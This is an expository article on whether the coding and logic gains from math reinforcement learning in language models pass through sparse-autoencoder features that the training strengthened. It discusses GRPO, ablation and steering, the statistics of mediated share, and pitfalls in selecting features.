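# How Much of the Coding and Logic Gain from Math Reinforcement Learning Runs Through Features That the Math Training Strengthened

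## The question and the tools it needs

Reinforcement learning on math is now a routine stage in training large language models. Developers give a model math problems with known answers, let it write out solutions, and adjust its parameters to make solutions that end in the right answer more likely. The model sometimes gets better at programming and logic puzzles too, even though the training problems include neither. Nobody has fully explained how this happens inside the model. One way to make the question precise is to ask what fraction of the coding or logic gain passes through internal features that the math training strengthened.

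In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with about seven billion parameters, only on 10,000 math problems. Its average score on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9.07 to 24.08 percent. One set consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out who lies and who tells the truth, and the other consists of logic-grid puzzles. The model's average score on two programming tests fell from 67.46 to 60.60 percent, with HumanEval rising from 70.12 to 82.00 and MBPP falling from 64.80 to 39.20.

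Other runs show smaller gains, or losses. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 math problems, and its knights-and-knaves score rose from 21.29 to 30.30 percent. They call this transfer negligible, and it looks small beside the 97.70 percent the same model reached when trained on the puzzles themselves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on identical math data moved a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model in opposite directions on many tasks outside math. A fraction of the gain is therefore meaningful only for a particular model, training run and test on which the score rose.

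### The training: rewards that a program can check

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker decides the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward R(y) of a response y as 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average of R(y) over the problems and the responses the model samples for them.

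The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model samples a group of answers, eight in Li and colleagues' math runs, and the checker scores every one. The algorithm then gives answer i an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

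Here G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem provides no reward signal. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, which it uses as a baseline. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need a second network.

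The reward in this procedure depends only on the final answer, and every token of a response receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive algebraic step or just a line break. Because the procedure doesn't refer to the model's internal features, researchers have to measure which ones grow stronger.

### Reading the model: the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model whose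 vectors have 1,536 numbers and pass through 28 layers. Math training changes the weights of the layers but not this layout. Researchers can therefore run the model from before the training (the base model) and after it (the math-trained model) on the same text and compare their vectors position by position.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or combination of many neurons. If that is right, the natural units of analysis are directions, and there may be many more of them than the vector has coordinates.

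A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find those directions. It takes a residual-stream vector x, describes it with a few features from a large learned set, and rebuilds the vector from that description. In the variant that matters most here, the TopK autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

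The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned bias, and sets all but the k largest results to zero. This gives the list z of feature activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the products. Du and colleagues used a dictionary of 12,288 features, eight per coordinate of x, and set k to 32. They also centered and rescaled x before encoding it. Each vector of 1,536 numbers becomes a sum of at most 32 directions plus a constant.

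Training adjusts the autoencoder's matrices and biases to minimize the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Earlier designs penalized the total activation instead of setting a hard limit k. This kept most features silent but also biased the activations downward, as Shu and colleagues explain. Neither design specifies what the features should mean. Researchers describe a feature afterwards by looking at the tokens on which it fires. Du and colleagues describe one of their features as firing on arithmetic operators and another as firing where a new reasoning step begins.

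When both models share one dictionary, each feature has two activations on the same math text, one before training and one after. A strengthened feature is, roughly, one whose activation went up. The exact measure matters a good deal because different measures identify different features.

The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error,

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

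and the full vector is therefore the sum of the active features' contributions, the decoder's constant and e. The model computes with all of x, so whatever information sits in e can affect its answers without appearing in any feature.

This leftover can be large. Du and colleagues report that their dictionary leaves 52.1 percent of the variance unexplained on the base model and 53.9 percent at the end of training, even though they trained it on vectors from both the base model and the later checkpoints. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses autoencoder features to guide reinforcement learning, tests a dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B-Base by measuring the cosine between the original and rebuilt vectors, which equals 1 when their directions coincide. On math text the cosine was 0.957 before reinforcement learning and 0.932 to 0.940 after it; on code it was 0.952 before and 0.945 to 0.949 after. A cosine of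 0.957 leaves at least 8 percent of the vector's squared length unaccounted for, and one of 0.932 leaves at least 13 percent. The figures for the two dictionaries are not directly comparable, because unexplained variance counts only departures from the average vector, whereas a cosine on raw vectors also depends on how well the average is rebuilt, and the decoder's constant can supply much of that average.

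### Changing the model: ablation and steering

A feature that grew stronger during math training may have nothing to do with the improved accuracy, and its description is not enough to show whether it does. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect in one direction across contexts, and features with clear descriptions could have weak or unexpected effects. To learn how a feature affects accuracy, one has to change it while the model is answering questions and then grade the answers.

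Ablation removes a feature's contribution. For example, a feature might fire at a plus sign with an activation of 0.6 in the base model and 1.4 in the math-trained model. To ablate it in the math-trained model, a researcher subtracts 1.4 times the feature's direction from the residual stream at that token. The other features and the reconstruction error stay the same, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. If the model now solves fewer logic puzzles, it was relying on the feature. A milder form of ablation sets the activation to a reference value, such as the base model's 0.6, which removes only the 0.8 added by training. This form is better for studying gains because the base model may have depended on the same feature, and setting it to zero would then destroy ability that the math training never supplied.

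Steering goes the other way and adds a feature's direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength α. To steer with the same imaginary feature, a researcher runs the base model, adds α times the direction at each token, and checks whether the model solves more puzzles than before. With a set S of features whose directions are d_f, the altered vector is

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

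The steering strength must be chosen carefully. When Du and colleagues steered their base model with features that the math training had amplified, accuracy under their strict grading rose up to a certain strength and fell to zero at twice that strength, because such a large addition moves the vector outside the range in which the later layers work properly. Steering is also cruder than training, because it adds the same amount everywhere, while the strength of a feature in a trained model varies with the text.

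Ablation and steering test different things, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other. A drop in accuracy after ablation suggests that the math-trained model needs the feature for its extra accuracy, while a rise after steering suggests that the feature is enough to produce some of that extra accuracy in the base model.

### Shared features or separate routes

The measurement is meant to distinguish between two explanations for a gain in code or logic. The first is that math training strengthened features that code and logic problems also use. For example, a feature that tracks a condition still to be satisfied, if the model has one, would help with both algebra problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles, so a model that learned to use it more in algebra would also improve on the puzzles. The second is that the gains came from largely separate features. Training changes weights throughout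 the network, so it could strengthen one group of features on math problems and a mostly different group on programming problems.

A researcher can test the two accounts by holding the features that math training strengthened at their base-model levels while the math-trained model solves logic puzzles. Most of the gain should vanish if the first account is right and survive if the second is. Real models may well fall in between, so the fraction of the gain that vanishes is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

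Either result would be hard to interpret. If the coding and logic gain survives when the features strengthened by math training are held fixed, it could run through different features from the math gain, or the shared part could lie in the reconstruction error, which holding features fixed does not control. If the gain disappears, the shared features might still affect mainly how the model lays out its answer, not how it reasons.

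There appears to be no published estimate of the fraction for code. A search of preprints on December 5, 2026 found none, but it did not cover the wider web. The two closest studies do not include a programming benchmark. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) zeroed a small set of features in math-trained models, which lowered accuracy on question answering and on a logic test. Amplifying the same features in the base models raised it. Du and colleagues steered a base model with features that math training had amplified, and report that this recovered around 80 percent of the gain on math problems.

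Published work has measured the fraction of the gain that runs through other carriers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) swaps the component of the activations that separates thinking mode from non-thinking mode between an 8B model before reinforcement learning and the same model after it. Putting the original component into the trained model removed 75 percent of the accuracy gain, while putting the trained component into the original model transferred only 50 percent. The measured fraction therefore depends on the direction of the swap, even when the carrier is the same. This carrier is also a whole subspace, which may contain many features.

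*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests how much of the gain can be transferred through text alone. A base model that took about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5 percent of the gain on 120 competition math problems. Each borrowed token also changes everything the base model writes after it, so the trained model influences far more than 4 percent of the text. The result doesn't show which features led the trained model to choose those tokens.

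## The gain in code or logic that has to be explained

The fraction of a gain that runs through strengthened features, or mediated share, is a quotient:

$$\text{mediated share} = \frac{\text{indirect effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

The total effect is the math-trained model's accuracy on a code or logic test minus the base model's accuracy on the same test. The indirect effect is the part of that difference that passes through the chosen features. Measuring the total effect takes only two ordinary test runs. Several groups have published both scores, and the differences range from large gains to large losses.

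### Gains and losses after math training

The most detailed set of runs comes from Li and colleagues, who combined two starting models with three choices of math data. Qwen2.5-7B-Base was only pretrained on text, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. In the quotient above, the "base model" is whichever of the two the reinforcement learning started from. The math data were DeepScaleR (a collection of problems with known answers), CountDown (a game of combining given numbers to reach a target), or both. The table lists the change on each test in percentage points. Its first row is the 10,000-problem run from the previous section.

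| Starting model | Math data | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Knights and knaves | Logic grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DeepScaleR | +11.88 | −25.60 | +8.85 | +21.19 |
| Base | CountDown | −46.34 | −29.40 | +3.54 | +20.84 |
| Base | both | −3.66 | −2.80 | +8.57 | +18.15 |
| Instruct | DeepScaleR | −4.88 | −9.20 | +14.86 | −1.84 |
| Instruct | CountDown | −3.05 | −1.60 | +14.15 | −2.14 |
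| Instruct | both | −2.44 | −8.40 | +16.72 | −6.86 |

When Li and colleagues compare whole domains, they use the third row, where puzzle scores rise by an average of 13.35 percentage points and code scores fall by 3.23 points. Both figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained on the two datasets together.

Knights-and-knaves accuracy rose in all six runs. Only one of the twelve code entries is positive, so this study has hardly any coding gain to explain.

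Other studies did find a gain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on math problems alone. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition-style programming, rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent. They also trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. That lowered the score to 21.9 or 23.5 percent, depending on whether the larger model wrote in its thinking mode. The coding gain therefore came from the reinforcement learning and not simply from exposure to the math problems. Because it is almost 11 points on a demanding test, it is also a good candidate for the total gain when calculating what share runs through features that the math training strengthened.

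*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on math alone improved LiveCodeBench accuracy, in models that had first been through supervised fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came in the second of several training stages, and the fourth added little. The coding gap between the weaker and stronger starting models shrank from 5.5 to 1.6 points by the third stage, so the weaker one gained about four points more.

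Math training also transferred best in a study of four domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and tested each version on the other three domains. The math version beat the base model in all three, including programming, and improved most on general knowledge, by 25.9 points.

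Zhu and colleagues measured these improvements in a compressed student model that had learned to imitate the reinforcement-trained model by adjusting only 3,984 numbers. The cross-domain comparison leaves out the reinforcement-trained model, so the figures don't give the total effect of the reinforcement training. They also subtracted a safety margin from the student's accuracy before comparing it with the base model, which makes each figure a lower bound that holds with high probability. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, their formula gives a margin of about 2.4 points at 95 percent confidence. The student's measured gain is therefore slightly larger than the printed one, but the gain of the reinforcement-trained model, whose features a researcher would want to study, is unknown.

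*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training small models to choose among candidate math answers, rather than write them, also improved their choices among programs. Training on programs helped little with math. Math training might improve a model's code in the same way if it makes the model better at judging its own drafts, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why the results differ

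Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its 32-billion-parameter version on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time: math, code, science, logic, program simulation or tables. Training on other domains readily improved scores on the easier code tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but improved LiveCodeBench scores considerably less and logic scores hardly at all. Their explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of math, code and science, so training in one of these areas can bring out knowledge the model already has in another. Logic grids are rarer in that text, they argue, so the model has to learn them from logic problems.

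That fits the low LiveCodeBench transfer in Qwen2.5 but seems to conflict with the 10.9-point gain that Huan and colleagues measured on the same family of tests. Differences between the starting models may explain this. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 29.7 percent of its LiveCodeBench problems before math training, whereas the Qwen2.5-7B models of Cheng and colleagues reached only about 11 percent after it. A test that is nearly impossible for one model may be moderately hard for another, so the base model's score is a better guide to difficulty than the name of the test.

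The gain also depends on the choice of math problems. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for up to 200 steps on either unfiltered math data or a harder selection. The harder problems produced better math scores, but HumanEval reached only 73.1 percent, against 82.3 with the unfiltered data. LiveCodeBench barely differed, at 10.7 and 11.1. They don't report a base-model score alongside these figures, so the size of each gain is unknown. But both runs started from the same model, so their total effects on HumanEval differ by 9.2 points whatever the starting score was. These figures are the best scores within the 200 steps, and HumanEval accuracy collapsed partway through the run on harder problems. A researcher who analyzed that run's final checkpoint could therefore be trying to explain a loss, even though the published score suggests a gain.

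Answer format can produce even larger differences. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then tested the resulting model with three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. With identical weights, the model scored 3.00 percent on MBPP with a plain template, 51.80 with the template from training and 64.40 with Qwen's own. Li and colleagues didn't publish the same comparison for their math-trained models, so it is unclear how much of the 25.60-point MBPP loss would remain with a different template. Cheng and colleagues started from the same Base model and saw MBPP scores improve with training on other domains, which is a reason to doubt that the loss reflects weaker programming.

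The logic-grid gain is doubtful for a similar reason. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 0.27 percent on these puzzles before training, while the Instruct version scored 31.50. Training the Base model on code alone raised its score to 31.24, higher than any math run did. Math training did not improve the Instruct version's score. Li and colleagues attribute the transfer from math to shared logical reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning with their template taught the Base model to give a completed grid in the expected format, which the Instruct version could already do.

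A second set of results supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, two math-focused models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, on newly generated logic grids. The models scored 1.00 and 0.62 percent, even with credit for partly correct grids. Even if the base model scored zero, the larger gain would be only one point, compared with 21 points in the first row of the table. A template mismatch can produce scores this low. Li and colleagues' puzzle-trained model solved 30.69 percent of the grids with its training template but 0.56 percent with Qwen's. It is not known whether a mismatch affected the two math-focused models.

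The logic gain is more reliable on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where math training improved both starting models. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this gain, since code training lowered the Base model's score from 17.86 to 13.85 percent. Code training raised the Instruct model's score from 10.14 to 17.57 percent, but every math run raised it to 24 percent or higher.

Code tests grade a program by running it on a limited set of inputs. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* notes that a buggy program can pass these tests and that an otherwise correct one can fail because of formatting or a runtime error. Strict and lenient scoring of the same answers can therefore give different total effects.

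### When a share stops making sense

The share is the strengthened features' contribution divided by the total effect, so it is undefined when the total effect is zero and hard to interpret when the total effect is small. Suppose an experiment finds that the features add 3 points of accuracy. If the math-trained model gained 12 points in total, the share is 25 percent. If it gained 1 point, the share is 300 percent. The features add the same 3 points in both cases, but in the second, something else in the model lowers accuracy by 2 points.

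Negative totals make the share even more misleading. The code average that fell by 3.23 points is an example. If the features lowered it by 2 points, their share would be −2 divided by −3.23, or 62 percent, which looks like the explained part of a gain. If they instead raised it by 2 points, their share would be −62 percent. A reader who saw only the percentages would probably think the first result was better.

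Huan and colleagues' own summary measure shows how badly a ratio can mislead with real data. Their Transferability Index compares improvement outside math with improvement in math. For each test they compute the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the old score. They then average the relative gains within each group of tests and take the ratio:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean relative gain on other reasoning tests}}{\text{mean relative gain on math tests}}$$

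The reinforcement-trained model, whose LiveCodeBench score rose by 10.9 points, has an index of +79.6. One of the supervised models, whose LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.2 points, has an index of +741.5. The supervised model's index is so high because of two small denominators. The first is its starting score of 10.7 percent on a planning test called ACPBench. It reached 69.3 percent after training, a relative gain of about 5.5, and without that gain the numerator, which covers four tests, would be slightly negative. The second is its mean relative gain in math, which was only about 0.18, so dividing by it multiplies the result by more than five.

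A mediated share avoids the first problem because it uses points rather than relative gains, but it is fully exposed to the second. Random error in the test scores makes this worse. To monitor training and choose checkpoints, Cheng and colleagues used up to 200 problems per test, usually with one answer to each. At an accuracy near 70 percent, a score from 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points if their errors are independent. On a test of that size, a true gain of zero could easily show up as a gain of 3 points, and a confidence interval for the share may then have no finite limits.

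The safer practice is to report the effects for each test in accuracy points, giving the base model's score, the math-trained model's score, and the number of points that pass through the features. Where the total effect is clearly above zero, the share that passes through the features can be reported too. Averaging over tests first is a mistake because the effects can go in opposite directions. In the first row of the table, the average code loss of 6.86 points combines a gain on HumanEval with a much larger loss on MBPP.

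By this standard, the LiveCodeBench gain in Qwen3-14B-Base and the knights-and-knaves gain in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are reasonable denominators if they hold up under a second prompt template. The HumanEval gain in Qwen2.5-7B-Base is about as large but less reliable, because adding CountDown to the training data turned it into a loss.

### Net gain and newly solved problems

A total effect of a few points can also be the net result of many gains and losses. For example, on a code test with 100 problems, the base model might solve 60 and the math-trained model 62, a net gain of 2 points. The math-trained model could have solved 12 problems that the base model failed and failed 10 that the base model solved, with 50 solved by both and 28 by neither.

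Now suppose a researcher sets the strengthened features back to their base-model levels. The math-trained model then fails 9 of the 12 problems it had gained and recovers 3 of the 10 it had lost, with no change on the rest. Its score drops from 62 to 56, so the indirect effect is 6 points and the mediated share is 6/2, or 300 percent. The separate counts are much easier to understand. The features account for 9 of the 12 new successes (75 percent) and 3 of the 10 new failures (30 percent), so strengthening them helped on more problems than it hurt.

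Benchmark tables show the net gain, which is also the denominator of the mediated share. The number of newly solved problems is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether math training taught the model something useful for code.

Counts of newly solved problems can mislead because language models usually sample their answers at random. If a model solves each of 40 problems half the time, two runs of the same model, with no training in between, would disagree on about 20 of them. The second run would appear to have gained about 10 problems and lost about 10. The 12 gains and 10 losses in the example could be mostly this random variation. The net gain of 2 is also unremarkable, since 22 coin flips, each counting as a gain or a loss, would typically produce a difference of four or five.

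Sampling each problem many times reduces the noise. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) uses 8 or 16 samples per problem for LiveCodeBench and 64 for small math competitions. It reports both average accuracy and the share of problems solved by at least one sample, which can move in opposite directions. After GRPO on math, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American math competition, rose from 23.5 to 28.6 percent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 63.3 to 56.7 percent. The model had become more reliable on some problems but no longer solved a few others in any of its attempts.

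The gain on a code or logic test can be measured by comparing each problem's solve rate before and after math training. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many apparent gains and losses arise by chance.

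## What counts as a feature strengthened by math training

Test scores are enough to measure the total effect. To measure the part that runs through strengthened features, a researcher also has to decide which features count as strengthened. A dictionary contains thousands of features, and many will activate slightly differently after math training. Published studies use different rules for which of these changes count.

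### Activation, firing rate and correlation with reward

The most direct measure is the change in a feature's mean activation, which Du and colleagues call drift. They average the activation of feature f over N math examples at training step t, then subtract the base model's average from the final one:

$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)} \qquad\qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

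Here z is the feature's activation on example i, step 0 is the base model and T is the last step. Across 13 checkpoints of one GRPO run, only about ten features drifted substantially. The largest drift was 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output, and 0.013 in layer 6, so which features appear strengthened also depends on the layer examined.

Du and colleagues also record a feature's firing rate, the fraction of examples on which it is active. Mean activation equals the firing rate times the average strength when the feature fires. The mean can therefore rise because the feature fires more often or more strongly, but the firing rate measures only how often it fires.

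Their remaining measure is the Spearman correlation between a feature's mean activation and the training reward. It uses only the order of the values across checkpoints, not their size. A feature whose activation rises every time the reward rises has a correlation of 1, even if the increases are small.

The invented example below shows how far the measures can disagree. It follows three features through five checkpoints while the reward climbs steadily.

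| Feature | Mean activation at the five checkpoints | Change in mean | Firing rate, first to last | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.20 | +0.10 | 10% to 10% | 0.5 |
| B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 0.08 | +0.06 | 10% to 40% | 0.9 |
| C | 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013, 0.014 | +0.004 | 5% to 7% | 1.0 |

The most strengthened feature is A by mean activation, B by firing rate and C by correlation. Feature A fires in as many places as before but twice as strongly, while feature C has barely changed.

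The change in a feature's mean activation is the best starting point for estimating a mediated share. The later test resets features to their base-model levels, which barely alters a feature whose activation has hardly changed. The mean can still miss a feature that rises in some contexts and falls by the same amount in others.

Correlation with reward is weaker evidence. Reward usually rises during training, so any feature that drifts slowly upward will correlate with it, even if it has no effect on the answers. A feature that matters can also correlate poorly with reward if it levels off early, because small fluctuations then decide much of its rank order. Du and colleagues report that about 86 percent of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps. In their run, selecting by correlation still produced the same kind of features as selecting by drift, mostly ones tied to formatting.

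The firing rate has a different problem in a TopK dictionary, which keeps only the k largest activations. A feature can stop firing because others have overtaken it, even though its own signal is unchanged. (Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, allow another measure, the ratio of a feature's decoder norms.)

### The same text or each model's own text

A feature's activation depends on the text as well as the model. A math-trained model writes different solutions than its base model does, so a feature may be more active after training only because the new solutions contain more of what it responds to.

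Suppose that in both models, a feature has an activation of 2.0 at every line break and 0 elsewhere. The base model writes 5 line breaks per 100 tokens, and the math-trained model writes 10. The feature's mean activation doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 when measured on each model's own solutions, but doesn't change when both models are measured on the same solutions. Training has made the model write line breaks more often, and something other than this feature's response must have caused that change.

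A researcher can separate the two effects by running the trained model on the base model's text. Let A(m, x) be the feature's mean activation when model m reads text x. Then

$$A(\text{trained}, x_{\text{trained}}) - A(\text{base}, x_{\text{base}}) = \big[A(\text{trained}, x_{\text{base}}) - A(\text{base}, x_{\text{base}})\big] + \big[A(\text{trained}, x_{\text{trained}}) - A(\text{trained}, x_{\text{base}})\big]$$

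The first bracket is the change in the model, and the second is the effect of the new text. In the line-break example, the first is 0 and the second is 0.10.

Du and colleagues measure drift in activations taken at the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything. The text is therefore the same before and after training, so differences in what the model writes can't cause the drift. But they sample only one position, and a feature that matters only in the middle of a long solution could change a great deal without showing any drift there.

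Using only the base model's solutions has a similar weakness, since they may lack the steps where a strengthened feature is active. The safest design runs both models on both sets of solutions. If a feature is more active in the trained model on both sets, the model itself has changed, and the result doesn't depend on which set the researcher chose.

### Only math problems may decide the selection

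Whatever measure of strengthening researchers use, they should apply it only to math problems. If they also use code or logic problems to choose the features, the selection itself can produce the result that the experiment is supposed to test.

If the coding gain comes entirely from features that are active on code and inactive on math, then the features strengthened on math account for none of it. But a researcher who selects the features that rose most on programming problems will pick exactly those code features. Resetting them to their base-model levels will remove the whole gain, so the mediated share will be near 100 percent. This result would show that features strengthened on code affect coding performance, but not whether math and code share features.

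Selecting features by their effect on code accuracy also tends to overstate that effect. If a researcher tests 100 features that have no effect, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard error of 3 points, the largest measured effect will typically be about 7.5 points. Reporting that effect from the same problems would present noise as a contribution. Testing the selected feature on new code problems would remove this error, but the feature would still have been chosen for its effect on code rather than because math training strengthened it.

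The rule also covers the layer, the number of features and the strength of the intervention, because trying several settings and keeping the one with the best code result also selects on code. The number of features matters especially, since a large enough set will include features that code depends on for unrelated reasons.

An experiment in *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to following this rule. The method estimates how much each internal component contributes to a correct final answer. It traces how the component affects the probability of every token in a solution and weights those effects by whether the solution succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues used it to select neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on problems from MATH-500, which contains 500 competition-style math problems. Amplifying those neurons raised accuracy on HumanEval, the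 programming test, from 11.58 to 21.34 percent.

That is evidence that some components useful for math are also useful for code. It doesn't show that math training strengthened them, because the experiment used a single model and did not compare it with an earlier one. A component can be essential to math even if its activation is the same before and after training. The reported results also use the best configuration found in a search over intervention settings for the methods compared. If HumanEval scores guided any of that search, the selection was not based on math alone.

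Features selected using only math problems can still include code features. Some sample solutions in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* include short Python programs that check the arithmetic. If a math-trained model writes more Python in its math solutions, features for Python syntax will look strengthened on math problems. A researcher can leave out the Python passages when measuring activations, or report the result both with and without them.

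### ReasonScore and features that respond to words

Some researchers look for reasoning features directly instead of comparing two models. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, introduced ReasonScore, a measure for finding features that are active around words associated with reasoning. To choose the words, they compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with reference solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that the model uses unusually often. These words, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", signal uncertainty, reflection or a change of approach.

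For feature i, the score is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{N}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{N}}$$

μᴿ is the feature's mean activation near the reasoning words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and μᴺ is its mean activation everywhere else. Dividing each mean by its sum over all features gives the feature's share of total activation. H is an entropy between 0 and 1, which is high when the feature responds evenly to all ten words and low when it responds to only one or two. The exponent α, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how heavily the score penalizes narrow features.

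For example, a feature might account for 2 percent of all activation near reasoning words and 0.5 percent elsewhere. If it responds evenly to the ten words, its score is 0.020 − 0.005, or 0.015. If it responds less evenly and its entropy is 0.5, the first term shrinks to about 0.012 and the score falls to about 0.007.

Galichin and colleagues applied the score to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They examined the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features by hand and judged that 46 corresponded to uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified features one at a time while the model solved problems. According to the abstract, performance on reasoning benchmarks improved by 2.2 percent and reasoning traces became 20.5 percent longer.

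Those two figures come from different features. Amplifying feature 4395 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.2 to 95.4 percent, or 11 more problems out of 500. Feature 16778 produced the 20.5 percent increase in length but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Length and accuracy don't always rise together. The largest gain on the 2024 AIME, from 53.3 to 66.7 percent (four more problems out of 30), came from feature 61104, which made the solutions slightly shorter.

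The later MATH-500 results for the chosen features are also likely to be somewhat too high, because of a selection problem like the one described above. Galichin and colleagues had tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and kept the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the solutions. Eight of the 46 had lowered accuracy, by up to 4 points. The results on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, are a fairer test because neither benchmark was used in the selection. The best gain on GPQA Diamond was 4 points.

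A single ReasonScore can't show whether training strengthened a feature, because it describes only one model. Galichin and colleagues looked for the features in the earlier model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training a dictionary on it and then adapting that dictionary in stages. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original dictionary. After the dictionary had adapted to both the reasoning model and its text, 51 or 60 percent had a close match, depending on the order of the stages. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning training, which would make them new rather than strengthened. But at least 40 percent had no match even at the final stage, although the reasoning model has them all, so a missing match is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

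Because ReasonScore starts from a list of words, it may mainly find features that detect those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility for features selected by comparing reasoning text with ordinary text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest standardized difference in activation between the two kinds of text. They then took a few words that strongly activate each feature and inserted them into ordinary web text. In every combination, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active, even though the text contained no reasoning.

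One of the dictionaries Ma and colleagues tested came from Galichin and colleagues. In it, 77 of the 100 features responded to inserted words when the reasoning text covered math problems, and 59 did when it covered general questions. Only 46 and 25 features, respectively, showed large effects. Ma and colleagues chose their 100 features by standardized difference rather than ReasonScore, so the experiment doesn't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues picked.

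For each of 248 features that had not responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues asked another language model to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This test is strict, because a feature that tracks reasoning well in everyday text can still fail on text designed as a counterexample.

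Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse dictionary would favor words. Suppose that activations during reasoning combine one constant cue, such as the word "wait", with content that varies over many directions. A sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If the cue has size 1 and the penalty removes 0.3 from each activation, the cue shrinks to 0.7. If the varying content also has total size 1 but is spread over 100 directions, its typical size is only 0.1 per direction, and by their formula less than 0.3 percent of its squared length survives. The calculation assumes an idealized dictionary, but it suggests that much of the content of reasoning could end up in the reconstruction error.

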